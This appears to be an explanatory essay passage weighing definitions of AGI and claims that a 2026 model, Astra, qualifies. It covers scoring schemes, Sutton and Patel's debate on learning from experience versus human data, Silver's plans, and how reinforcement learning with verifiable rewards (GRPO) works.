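Even someone who had tested Astra on everything would still have to combine the results. *A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, borrows a method from human intelligence testing. It defines AGI as an AI at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult, and takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test results tend to go together in people. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge in the middle, and narrow skills at the bottom. The paper adapts tests designed for people to measure ten broad abilities, each contributing up to 10% of the total score.

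GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The most serious weakness was storing long-term memories. Both models are older than Astra, so their scores don't show how Astra would do, but the proofs of 2026 would add little under this scoring method. Mathematics is one of the ten abilities and is worth at most 10 points, so a model that solves problems that defeated every mathematician gets no more credit than one that reaches the level of a well-educated adult. Memory storage is scored separately, and a model that stores no new memories loses 10 points regardless of its mathematical ability.

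Adding up the ten abilities with equal weights is a choice that affects the result. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on long-term memory storage would score 90%, which sounds close to AGI, but a person with the same profile would have severe amnesia and would struggle to hold most jobs. Another common way to average, multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root, would give the same system a zero. The two methods agree only when all the scores are equal, so a total like 57% is a rough measure of progress and doesn't show how far a system is from AGI.

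Tests for people also rely on the fact that human abilities tend to occur together. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute looked for this pattern in the scores of 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025. In people, a single common factor typically explains 40–60% of the variation in test scores. Among 19 models with results on the same five benchmarks, it explained 90%. On a set of four benchmarks, however, the share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024, when developers began to specialise models in reasoning.

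The last group contained only four models, so the fall could be noise. The 90% figure is also probably too high, because newer models are better than older ones at almost everything. A common factor describes the differences between models, not how good any of them is, so a group of models that are all bad could still have a very strong common factor. Krakauer's data therefore can't show whether a given model is AGI, but they weakly support the idea that a score in mathematics is becoming a worse guide to ability elsewhere.

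Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that the question has no answer until somebody specifies the tasks. His measure of generality is an average:

$$G_{\mu}(A;B) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}\left[\Pi(\tau, A; B)\right]$$

A is the system, and B is its budget of computing, memory, time and other resources. τ (tau) is a task, and Π (capital pi) is the system's score on it. μ (mu) is the mix of tasks, meaning how often each kind comes up. G is the system's expected score on a task drawn from that mix.

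Astra's average score depends heavily on the mix of tasks. It is about 92% if nine-tenths of the tasks resemble FrontierMath and one-tenth resemble AutomationBench, but about 47% if those proportions are reversed. Legg and Hutter's formula also involves a choice of weights, since it gives more weight to simpler environments.

Majumdar also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system no longer qualify as AGI. Whether this is true depends on what "small" means. If it means replacing 1% of the tasks, the average score can fall by at most one percentage point, which matters only if the system was barely over the threshold. If it means changing every task slightly, for example by rewording it, the average could collapse, because the system might fail all the new versions. Robustness to rewording is therefore worth testing directly.

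He also shows that no computable procedure can correctly certify, for every possible system, whether it is AGI. This does not by itself rule out certifying particular systems. Programmers can prove that many particular programs stop, even though the halting problem has no general solution.

Majumdar's argument works well against Huang, who named no tasks, budget or standard. But it doesn't favour the sceptics, because "Astra is not AGI" is just as incomplete. Majumdar also applies the argument to people, saying that human competence reflects adaptation to a narrow range of tasks, so "human-level" does not pick out a general ability in any formal sense. Anyone who uses this argument to deny that Astra is general therefore has to explain why people count as general.

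### The argument that AGI is impossible

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that AGI is mathematically impossible, which is a much stronger claim. They do not think the mind contains anything non-physical. Their argument is about which processes mathematics can model, and it depends on a property called ergodicity.

They illustrate the property with a gamble. A player starts with $100 and tosses a coin repeatedly. Heads multiplies the money by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average wealth of a huge number of players grows by 5% per toss, because the mean of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05. But one head and one tail turn $100 into $90, so almost every player ends up with next to nothing. In an ergodic process, the average over many cases equals the average over one long history. Here the two differ, so the process is non-ergodic, and the average over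 all players is a bad guide to what will happen to any one of them.

Machine learning, they continue, adjusts a model until it makes few errors on past examples. This guarantees good performance on new cases only if those cases come from the same distribution. Human beings and their surroundings are complex systems that keep changing without repeating, so the guarantee never applies. Computers can only run models, and nobody can build an adequate model of such a system, so they conclude that no program can reproduce what human intelligence does.

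Landgrebe and Smith consider two theoretical replies. The first cites a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as one likes. They answer that the theorem does not show that training would find the right network, and that it assumes there is a stable function to approximate. The second reply is that the brain is a physical system, so a computer could simulate it. They answer that this would require the equations and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, as well as the brain's surroundings, and that nobody can get these.

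Both answers are reasonable, but the main argument moves too quickly from "no guarantee" to "impossible". Someone who emigrates has also learned only from the past and has no guarantee of coping in the new country, yet most people manage. Landgrebe and Smith need to show that people have some way of handling change that no machine could have. The fact that nobody can model a brain in full doesn't show this, because engineers can build something that does a job without copying whatever did it before, as they did when they built aeroplanes without a detailed model of a bird. A machine that kept learning could also adjust to some of the changes, and Richard Sutton's objections to language models start from their failure to keep learning.

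Landgrebe and Smith also reject benchmark scores as evidence, because the answers may have been in the models' training data and companies optimise for the tests. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a coding test on which the best systems scored nearly 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026, after its staff examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Both faults make the scores unreliable, but memorised solutions raise them, while some of the flawed tests lowered them by rejecting correct code.

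Neither fault can explain the open problems that AI solved in 2026. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics has fixed rules and is therefore not the kind of open-ended environment they have in mind. That would save their thesis, but only by narrowing it to the claim that machines cannot reach full human ability at things like conversation and adapting to unfamiliar situations. The narrower thesis would allow machines that can outdo every mathematician. Tests would have to determine whether machines can converse and adapt well enough to count as AGI, and the argument from ergodicity does not define that threshold.

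### Whether the label is useful

Barto, Sutton's fellow Turing Award winner, doubts that AGI is worth aiming for. "I don't see the utility of making human-level intelligence a goal," he told Brodsky in *Pioneering reinforcement learning researcher contemplates AI's future*. He distinguishes that goal from understanding how human intelligence works. He finds more specific applications promising, such as robots that help people with disabilities and medical treatments that need a long series of decisions. His view is about what researchers should work on, so he could hold it even if Astra passed every test on AGI Society's list.

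The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the label for a different reason. Their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone* argues that no capability threshold will have sudden economic effects, because companies and institutions take a long time to adapt to a new technology. If that is right, knowing when a system first qualifies as AGI would do very little to help a business or government decide what to do next.

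Many executives had also turned against the term AGI before Astra. Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* lists several, including Marc Benioff of Salesforce, who called AGI marketing "hypnosis", and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who called the term outdated. Gizmodo suspects that they were backing away from a promise they couldn't fulfill with their technology. That can't be the whole explanation, because the models have improved enormously since then and Altman still called the term irrelevant shortly before Astra's release.

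An obvious reply is that people need to know what the word means because contracts, investment and policy depend on it. The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft was the clearest case. According to Gizmodo, leaked documents defined AGI as a system that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Under that definition, a narrow product that sold well could count as AGI, while a fully general one that the company gave away might not. The companies changed their terms in April, so the contract is now a weaker reason to care about the definition. When a reporter asked Brockman in September whether he was formally declaring AGI, he described AGI as more of a spiritual concept, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026).

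The need for investment can give companies a reason to claim AGI. Walsh agrees with Altman about the term, but told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Fortune (2026) reports that Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang did have one. The Next Web notes that Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and that Huang's post was a reply to the head of Crusoe, a data-centre builder that was itself raising about $3 billion. A financial interest doesn't make a claim false, but it is a good reason to ask for a definition and a test before investing on the basis of that claim.

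Governments would need the same before they could tie a rule to the arrival of AGI, and no regulator currently certifies that AGI has arrived. Governments can often avoid the problem by regulating something more specific. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. His argument does not depend on whether Astra is AGI.

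### Whether critics keep moving the threshold

People who accept the claim often complain that critics raise the standard whenever a system meets it. Forrester, a consultancy, accuses Marcus of this. Marcus helped write Hendrycks's definition, which requires the abilities of a well-educated adult, but after Astra he pointed to the ten tasks in his bet. Forrester rightly says that several of these tasks look more like superintelligence.

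Critics can fairly accuse Marcus of preferring the harder of two standards, but not of inventing it after the easier one had been met. He and Brundage published their list of tasks ten months before Hendrycks's definition and 20 months before Astra. *2025 in AI predictions* also records his forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025.

In August 2025, Forrester defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. It now judges that Astra clearly builds tools, barely qualifies as learning because the learning ends with each session, and is weak at collaboration. It concludes that AGI is here but "barely competent". However, the stage it calls competent requires only effective work within a specific domain under close supervision, and most researchers would call such a system narrow.

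Definitions of AGI have also become less demanding. According to Scientific American, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Later definitions often dropped the physical tasks. Marcus and Brundage left them out so that their bet would not depend on advances in robotics, and Morris and colleagues made them optional. Brockman's standard is lower than the one in OpenAI's charter. If the people who make the claim can revise their definitions, critics can too, provided they give a reason.

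Critics sometimes have a good reason to change their test for AGI. After Deep Blue, it was reasonable to conclude that chess was a poor test of general intelligence. A critic can also consistently hold that solving unfamiliar puzzles is necessary for AGI but not sufficient, just as passing anatomy is only one of the requirements for becoming a doctor. Accusing a critic of moving the goalposts is fair only when the critic has said in advance what would be enough, a system does it, and the critic then asks for more.

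Some arguments leave the critic no way to lose. Huxiu's article argues that the disagreement over Astra itself shows that AGI has not arrived, because a system that had really crossed the threshold would have ended the dispute. But people who use different definitions can disagree forever about a system even when they all know what it can do, so by this standard AGI might never arrive, however capable machines became. Marcus has taken more of a risk, because judges can decide whether AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. If they find that it can and he then asks for a harder test, Forrester's complaint will be justified.

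## The argument of Sutton and Silver that systems must learn from experience

Marcus's bet is about what AI can do by a certain date. Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award with Barto, objects to how language models learn, so a high test score wouldn't by itself change his mind. He explained his objection in a September 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton*. Patel disagreed with much of it and later wrote a longer reply, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*.

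Sutton argues, roughly, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and that predicting text is not a goal about the world. A system without a goal has no ground truth, meaning nothing makes one response right and another wrong. It can only imitate people, who have models of the world, and has no such model itself. If he is right, a language model is not a general intelligence however well it writes, and is a poor starting point for building one.

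### Goals

Sutton takes his definition of intelligence from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who called it "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". This is close to Legg and Hutter's informal definition but doesn't require achieving goals in a wide range of environments, so a program whose only goal is to win at chess would have some intelligence by this standard.

Patel replied that language models do have a goal, which is to predict the next token. Sutton answered that this isn't a goal, because predicting the tokens doesn't influence them. In the playground example, climbing puts the agent at the top of the slide, whereas in pretraining the next text is the same whatever the model predicted. Sutton is right about pretraining, and Patel granted that prediction is not a goal about the external world.

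In his follow-up, Patel argued that imitation is just reinforcement learning with very short episodes, each one token long. There is more to this than it might seem. Suppose a model guesses the next token and gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If p is the probability that it guesses the right token, its expected reward is also p. Pretraining instead increases the logarithm of p. Calculus relates the two:

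$$\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$$

The symbol ∇ (the gradient) stands for the adjustment to the weights that increases a quantity fastest. The left side is the average adjustment from trial and error, and ∇ log p is the adjustment from pretraining. Both point in the same direction, but the first is p times the size of the second. When the model gives the right token a probability of 50%, it learns half as fast from trial and error as from pretraining. At one in 10,000, it learns 10,000 times more slowly, because pretraining shows the model the right token, while in trial and error the model has to pick it by chance.

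So Patel is right that the two methods are closely related. But he hasn't shown that a pretrained model has a goal in Sutton's sense, because nothing the model does in a one-token episode affects what happens next.

### Whether mathematics supplies a goal

Patel's best reply was that a model that had recently reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad seemed to have the goal of getting the problems right, at least after the training that follows pretraining. Sutton largely agreed that in mathematics such systems "can have a goal to find the proof". But he said that mathematics differs from the physical world because it is more like standard planning. The rules determine the consequences of each step in a proof, whereas an agent has to learn the consequences of its physical actions.

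This concession is bigger than Sutton made it sound. A few minutes later he said that large language models were trying to get by without a goal. That is true of a model that has only been pretrained, but RL with verifiable rewards favours correct answers over humanlike ones, which gives the model a goal by Sutton's own definition.

It doesn't matter that people chose the goal. Patel, putting Sutton's case as strongly as he could, described the tasks used in this training as playgrounds that humans have furnished. But Sutton told Patel that the reward function is arbitrary. It might be winning at chess or, for a squirrel, getting nuts, and the squirrel didn't choose its reward either.

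Mathematics does differ from the physical world, but much of what models do falls somewhere in between. A coding agent that runs a program on an unfamiliar computer can't work out the result from known rules alone, because the result also depends on what else is installed there. Sutton had acknowledged something similar in April 2025, when *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) described agents that run code and observe what happens as part of a transition to learning from experience. Patel's reply therefore rebuts the claim that language models cannot have goals, but it does not show that developers can supply a good reward for every task.

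### Ground truth

Patel also suggested that human text could give a model a prior, or a reasonable set of initial beliefs, which it could improve through experience. Sutton rejected this, arguing that a prior is a first guess at the truth and that a language model has no truth to guess at, because nothing defines the right thing to say.

The reply works once reinforcement learning has supplied a definition. A map can help a walker even if the mapmaker didn't know the walker's destination. Similarly, what a model learned about algebra by predicting textbooks becomes useful knowledge when the model starts getting rewards for correct proofs.

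It may even be necessary. RL strengthens successful attempts, so it needs some successes to begin with. Suppose a proof takes 50 good steps in a row. A model that picks a good step half the time will find the proof about once in a quadrillion attempts, but one that picks a good step 90% of the time will find it about once in 200. Real systems can backtrack, so their odds are better, but a good starting point still helps enormously. For this reason, Patel argues that RL could not have produced an olympiad gold medallist from scratch.

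Sutton also objects that language models are never surprised. He says a model can answer a question about what a user will say next, but doesn't change if the user says something else. Patel replied that a model working on a problem often notices that its approach is failing and tries another. Sutton was not persuaded, but he and Silver wrote in their paper that an RL algorithm may adapt by any means, including "in-context based on feedback from the environment". By that definition, Patel's example counts as learning, though it may not last beyond the session.

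### Imitation and world models

Sutton thinks a world model has to predict what will happen, whereas a language model predicts what a person would say. He writes in his lecture slides that "to know is to predict experience". Patel replies that language models can teach him about subjects from biology to history, and that anyone who denies they have a world model is defining the term by how a system acquired its knowledge instead of by what it can do.

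Patel is more convincing here, because people write down what happened as well as what they think. To predict the last line of a laboratory report, a model has to predict the result of the experiment. But a model trained this way will also learn any errors in the reports, and Sutton is more convincing when he says that it cannot check its beliefs against the consequences of its own actions.

The agent that Sutton would like to build has four parts. A policy chooses actions, and a perception component works out what situation the agent is in. A value function estimates how well things are going, and a transition model predicts what each action will lead to. The value function lets the agent learn before the final result is known, by a method called temporal-difference learning, which Sutton invented. It uses the error

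$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where V(s) is the value of the old situation, V(s′) is the value of the new one, and r and γ are the reward and discount from the slide example. Suppose a chess player estimates a 50% chance of winning, captures a piece and now estimates 70%. With no reward yet and γ at 1, δ is 0.2, and this increase immediately reinforces the capture. Sutton told Patel that the same mechanism explains how someone can spend ten years building a company before getting paid.

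The transition model learns from everything the agent observes, which is a big advantage over learning only from a final right-or-wrong mark. Such a mark carries at most one bit of information on average, and only about 0.08 bits if 1% of attempts succeed, even when each attempt is tens of thousands of tokens long. Patel accepts that animals learn far more from each experience, and that real AGI would have to do the same.

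The two also disagreed about whether people learn by imitation. Sutton said that infants wave their hands and move their eyes without any examples to follow, and that squirrels learn about the world without going to school. Patel, citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on how culture accumulates, said that hunting a seal in the Arctic takes so many steps that nobody could work them all out alone, so young hunters have to copy their elders. Sutton agreed, but called imitation a small addition to learning by trial and error.

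Sutton said that if we understood a squirrel, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. The remaining gap is small only if the aim is to explain what humans share with other animals. A commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* noticed that Sutton's example of intelligence was an infant, while Patel was thinking of science, mathematics and engineering. Sutton could be right about squirrels, but that would have little bearing on whether AI meets the definition in OpenAI's charter, which concerns economically valuable work, and squirrels don't do any.

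### The Bitter Lesson

Patel found it odd that Sutton rejects language models, because many people who build them cite his most famous essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, as their justification. The essay argues that across 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge, because computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper (Sutton, 2019). In chess, most researchers had tried to build in human understanding of the game, and were dismayed when a program based on massive search beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

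Sutton describes a pattern in AI research. Researchers build their knowledge into a system, which helps in the short term, but progress eventually levels off. A breakthrough then comes from the opposite approach of scaling up search and learning. Sutton calls the lesson bitter because this approach succeeds over the one researchers favored.

Sutton thinks language models are both an example of this lesson and a counterexample. They used a general learning method and vast amounts of computation to master language, a field once dominated by hand-written rules, but what they learn comes from people, and the supply of human text is finite. Sutton expects systems that learn from experience to overtake language models, which would complete the fourth stage.

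Applying "The Bitter Lesson" to language models stretches the original argument. The essay criticized researchers who programmed in their own ideas about how to see or play chess, and nobody programs the contents of the internet into a language model by hand. The comparison is still reasonable, because relying on human text could lead to the same plateau. But that plateau is a prediction, and the models improved enormously in the year after the interview.

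Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and add experience later. Sutton said this need not be bad in principle but had always turned out badly in practice, perhaps because people become attached to the approach based on human knowledge. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from human games first, while its successor AlphaZero learned entirely by playing itself and was better. But AlphaGo was already superhuman. This history supports Sutton's view that learning from experience wins in the end, but it also supports Patel's suggestion that starting from human data might lead to AGI first. Sutton also told Patel that the lesson describes a particular 70 years and need not hold for the next 70.

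### Sutton's position in 2026

In July 2026 Sutton started a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). He and his co-founder, Khurram Javed, explained their views in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia. Sutton called language models an amazing scientific breakthrough in the use of language, but said that language is only "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". He did not explain how he arrived at this figure, so it is best read as a claim that most of the work remains. The figure also refers to fluent use of language, and a model that can operate a spreadsheet or find a new proof does more than that.

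He called synthetic data, which a program generates for training, "a big mistake" because the world is far more complex than any simulation of it. Javed added that humans still have to decide which synthetic data is good, and asked who would generate it if all the engineers at the big laboratories went on holiday. If someone wanted a drone that navigates by echolocation, as a bat does, experts would first have to work out what the right data looks like, unless the drone could learn from its own flights.

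Sequoia's interviewer pointed out that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation and that this seems to work. Javed replied that it takes a large team of engineers to build the simulator and keep correcting it. He makes a good argument about cost, but in doing so concedes that synthetic data can work. The dependence on engineers is also shrinking, since other models helped supervise Astra's training. Sutton and Javed also accept some data that a program generates. AlphaZero, for example, generated its own games, which got harder as it improved. The objection is much stronger against a fixed procedure for generating data, which Silver and Sutton say a learning agent will quickly outgrow.

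Sutton's third claim was that no system in the field learns a model of the world and then plans with it, though he sounded unsure and said there might be a counterexample. MuZero, which Silver helped build at DeepMind, is one. Communications of the ACM notes that AlphaGo's successors eventually learned to play without being told the rules. MuZero learned how its moves would affect the game and used that knowledge to plan. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to planning with abstractions that the system has discovered for itself, which is much easier to defend. MuZero's model looks ahead one move at a time, while a person planning a trip thinks about taking a flight, not about each step to the gate.

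### The era of experience

Silver led reinforcement learning at DeepMind and was central to AlphaGo and AlphaZero. His paper with Sutton divides the recent history of AI into three periods. In the era of simulation, RL systems became superhuman at games but couldn't handle the open-ended problems of the real world. In the era of human data, language models gained broad abilities but lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves. Silver and Sutton expect an era of experience to combine the strengths of both.

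Sutton and Silver think agents will need to change in four ways. An agent should have one continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, so that a health assistant, for example, could learn how its earlier advice affected a user's sleep. It should act through sensors and software as well as through conversation. It should plan by predicting the consequences of its actions, possibly using a form of reasoning quite unlike human language. And its rewards should be *grounded*, meaning they come from what happens in the world.

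With human feedback as developers commonly use it, an expert might, for example, read a cake recipe and judge whether it looks good, whereas a grounded reward would come from someone who had eaten the cake. For a broad goal such as getting fitter, Silver and Sutton suggest using a neural network to combine measurements such as heart rate and steps taken into a reward, and adjusting the network if the user is dissatisfied.

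The paper makes two arguments that relying on human data limits what AI systems can achieve. The first is that an agent cannot discover strategies that its human raters fail to appreciate. This is true, but people can often recognise a better answer than they could have produced. The limit set by raters is therefore higher than the raters' own ability.

The second argument is that imitation can reproduce existing knowledge but can't add to it. An agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and would have needed experiments to do better. Silver and Sutton start with the cautious claim that imitation "in isolation" probably cannot reach superhuman intelligence in many important areas. Later they say more broadly that RL centred on human data leaves agents unable to go beyond existing human knowledge.

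In April 2026, Silver went further. Most AI companies hope to use language models' coding and research skills to reach superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, but Silver expects this to fail, according to WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*. He compared human data to a fossil fuel and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable one. Patel, who credits the comparison to the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, had used it to reach the opposite conclusion. He argued that fossil fuels were not a dead end, because civilisation could not have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels.

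### A company that wants no human data

Silver is now trying to build a system without that fuel. He left DeepMind to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. It raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation, the largest first funding round in European history, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*. By September Silver had hired four former DeepMind colleagues, three of whom had worked with him on AlphaStar, which could beat the best human players at the video game StarCraft II. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, has used AI to discover new RL algorithms.

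The company wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience, starting with basic motor skills. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, its investors Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin say the plan involves "no pre-training". Sutton's argument does not require skipping pretraining. He told Sequoia that there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge, and Javed said a company can do as much pretraining as it likes, as long as the system keeps learning afterwards.

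Starting from nothing makes the first rewards very hard to get. Go avoids this problem because when two beginners play each other, one has to win, and each has an opponent of its own standard. But an agent that presses keys at random will almost never fix a software bug. Ineffable could add a reward for curiosity, or give its agent a long series of tasks that start out easy. But if people have to design the series, the tasks will reintroduce much of the human knowledge that the company left out of the training data.

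The agent would also have to learn about people, because nobody can discover English or contract law by experimenting alone. Silver and Sutton answer in their paper that experience and human data are not exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience and much of that experience involves humans. A superlearner could likewise learn English by talking to people. But if it may also read books, it would differ from a language model only in when and how it learns from them, and it would no longer be learning without human data in any strict sense.

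### Whether the proofs of 2026 broke the ceiling

The AI proofs of 2026 went beyond existing human knowledge, yet they came from companies whose models start by learning from human text. These proofs should not exist if human data imposes a ceiling on every system that starts with it. AlphaGo had already given a reason to doubt such a ceiling. Dean (2026) recounts in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, AlphaGo played a move that its engineers estimated a human would choose one time in 10,000. The move astonished the commentators, and AlphaGo won the game.

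The paper's more careful claim, that imitation alone is not enough, still holds. OpenAI's account of Astra's training is too brief to show how much RL contributed to the mathematics, but the evidence from DeepMind's earlier system, AlphaProof, is clearer. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs by humans, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs, and reached medal standard at the olympiad. This is good evidence for the value of RL and for Patel's view that human data is a useful place to start, but it doesn't support Ineffable's decision to leave human data out.

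Sutton can accept all the proofs without changing his position, because he never said that AI would fail at mathematics. He told Sequoia that "we can do the math things" because the rules are known, and he had made the same exception for mathematics when speaking to Patel in September 2025, before any of the proofs appeared.

Another of his claims looks weaker. He told Patel that nothing in the training algorithms makes a model generalise well, and that success on mathematics problems might not count as generalisation, because a problem may have only one solution. But an open problem has countless possible approaches, and almost all of them fail. A model that finds one that works, with a construction new to a specialist like Moshkovitz, has probably carried over something useful from other problems. Sutton could credit the researchers who kept adjusting the models until they generalised,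 but that would still mean the current approach can produce good generalisation.

Silver's prediction about superintelligence is harder to judge from mathematics, because a computer can check the answer without a physical experiment. One of the paper's own examples, the search for a stronger material, would be a better test. An agent can start with everything people have written about materials, but at some point somebody has to make a sample and pull on it until it breaks. If systems that began as language models can learn from thousands of such results and then find materials that no expert would have tried, Silver's claim of a ceiling will be hard to defend in materials science too.

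## The case from reinforcement learning for the current path

Silver and Sutton see human text as a limit on what RL can achieve, but many of the RL researchers who helped build today's language models think human text finally made RL work. They point to the years before language models, when RL agents that learned from scratch became champions at single games but could do little else.

### What reinforcement learning lacked

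Two years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, Irpan (2018) wrote in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* that whenever people asked him whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem, he said no, and thought he was right at least 70% of the time. One of the best systems of the day needed 18 million frames, or about 83 hours of play, to match people at a typical Atari game, which most people pick up in a few minutes.

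Much of the trouble was exploration, because an RL agent learns only from what it happens to try. Irpan describes a simulated two-legged robot that was rewarded for moving forward and learned to slide along on its back. His best guess is that it found that falling forward earned more reward than standing still, then that a hard push turned the fall into a backflip, which earned slightly more. From there, he suggests, learning to slide on its back was easier than learning to get up and run. Anyone watching knows that running is better, but the robot had only a list of numbers describing its body and a number for the reward.

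Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in his April 2025 essay *The Second Half* that the missing piece in RL had been the priors, meaning whatever an agent knows before it starts. He divides RL into the algorithm, the environment and the priors. Researchers had spent decades on the algorithm. OpenAI's early plan was to work on environments instead, by turning games, websites and eventually whole computers into places where an agent could practise. This led to strong play at the video game Dota and a dexterous robotic hand, but an agent that had mastered one domain was no use in another, and OpenAI never came close to solving computer use. Yao concluded that a model could get the priors by predicting text, "in a way totally unrelated from RL".

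Noam Brown, who built poker programs before he joined OpenAI, draws a similar lesson from AlphaZero. In The Transcript Desk's May 2026 interview *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*, he accepts that a big enough network with enough RL could in principle do without any prior, but says this is "not very practical". Leaving out human games worked for Go but didn't work very well when researchers tried it in StarCraft, probably because a StarCraft player has so many more possible actions. Silver's new company has AlphaStar veterans who presumably know about this problem.

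Matt Riemer, a research engineer at IBM, told Brodsky that RL had lacked the understanding of the world needed to "structure its exploration more logically", and that language models were starting to provide it. He called exploration both RL's biggest selling point and its biggest limitation outside simulations, because a bad experiment in the real world can break something.

Brown's interviewer, Francois Chaubard, tried to find a case where this would fail. He thought that a model that had seen only bubble sort, a slow way of putting a list in order, could never reason its way to merge sort, which is much faster. Brown agreed that a model trained on nothing else probably wouldn't get there, and said this is why pretraining data has to be diverse. But if the model has any chance of stumbling on merge sort, the faster sorting is easy to detect and training can then build on it, so a lot depends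 on how small that chance is.

### Thinking as an action

Prior knowledge doesn't help an agent much if the agent can't use it. In 2019 Yao trained an agent built on GPT-2, an early language model, to play text adventures. It needed millions of steps to improve at one game, and what it learned didn't transfer to the next. People play a new adventure reasonably well from the start, and Yao noticed that they can think in a way his agent couldn't, for example that the dungeon is dangerous, that they need a weapon and that there might be one in the locked chest. The newer systems can write out thoughts like these before acting.

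In classical RL theory, letting a model think before it acts is a terrible idea, because it adds a vast number of actions that don't affect the game. Yao compares it to choosing between two boxes, one of which contains $1 million. A random choice is worth $500,000 on average, but with 998 more empty boxes it is worth only $1,000. He believes thinking helps anyway because the model has been trained on similar "boxes" in all kinds of games, and so can partly predict which thoughts will be useful. Yao admits he can't fully explain this, and it is more an intuition than an argument.

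Some experimental evidence now supports the importance of priors. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment in which models learned chess in the same stages as a commercial language model: first predicting human games, then imitating written reasoning, then RL with verifiable rewards. Models that predicted the games better after pretraining also tended to do better after RL. Each doubling of the pretraining data increased the benefit of additional RL by about the same amount. Language models with a billion weights, pretrained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of text, showed a similar pattern in mathematics.

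The chess experiment is good evidence that human data makes RL more productive, but it doesn't show that RL needs human data, because AlphaZero became superhuman at chess without training on any human games. Silver could accept the result. Human data matters more for tasks like fixing software, where early successes are rare.

### How the update works

The best-known public example of RL with verifiable rewards is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek trained a related model, R1-Zero, with RL directly after pretraining, without first training it to imitate worked examples of reasoning. It trained both models with the algorithm group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), and *RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026) describes R1-Zero as "GRPO scaled up".

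For each question, the model makes a group of attempts, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then works out how much better or worse each attempt was than the group as a whole:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, and A_i is its *advantage*. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The advantages add to zero. On an easier question, with seven of the eight correct, each correct attempt would get about +0.38 and the wrong one would get about −2.65.

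In its simplest form, the update moves the weights in the direction

$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \,\nabla \log \pi(o_i)$$

where G is the number of attempts and π(o_i) is the probability that the model gave to attempt o_i, token by token. The gradient of log π is the same quantity that pretraining uses, except that here the text comes from the model and the advantage decides how strongly, and in which direction, to learn from it. The two correct attempts become more likely and the six wrong ones less likely.

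To illustrate the effect with a toy example, suppose there are only two ways to tackle the question, a single weight controls the choice, and the model picks the right way 25% of the time. With a step size of 1, one update raises this to 34%. If each new group of attempts matches the current odds, two more updates raise it to about 45% and then 58%. Real updates use a far smaller step size. The full algorithm also limits how much one batch of attempts can change the probability of any token, and can penalise the model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself.

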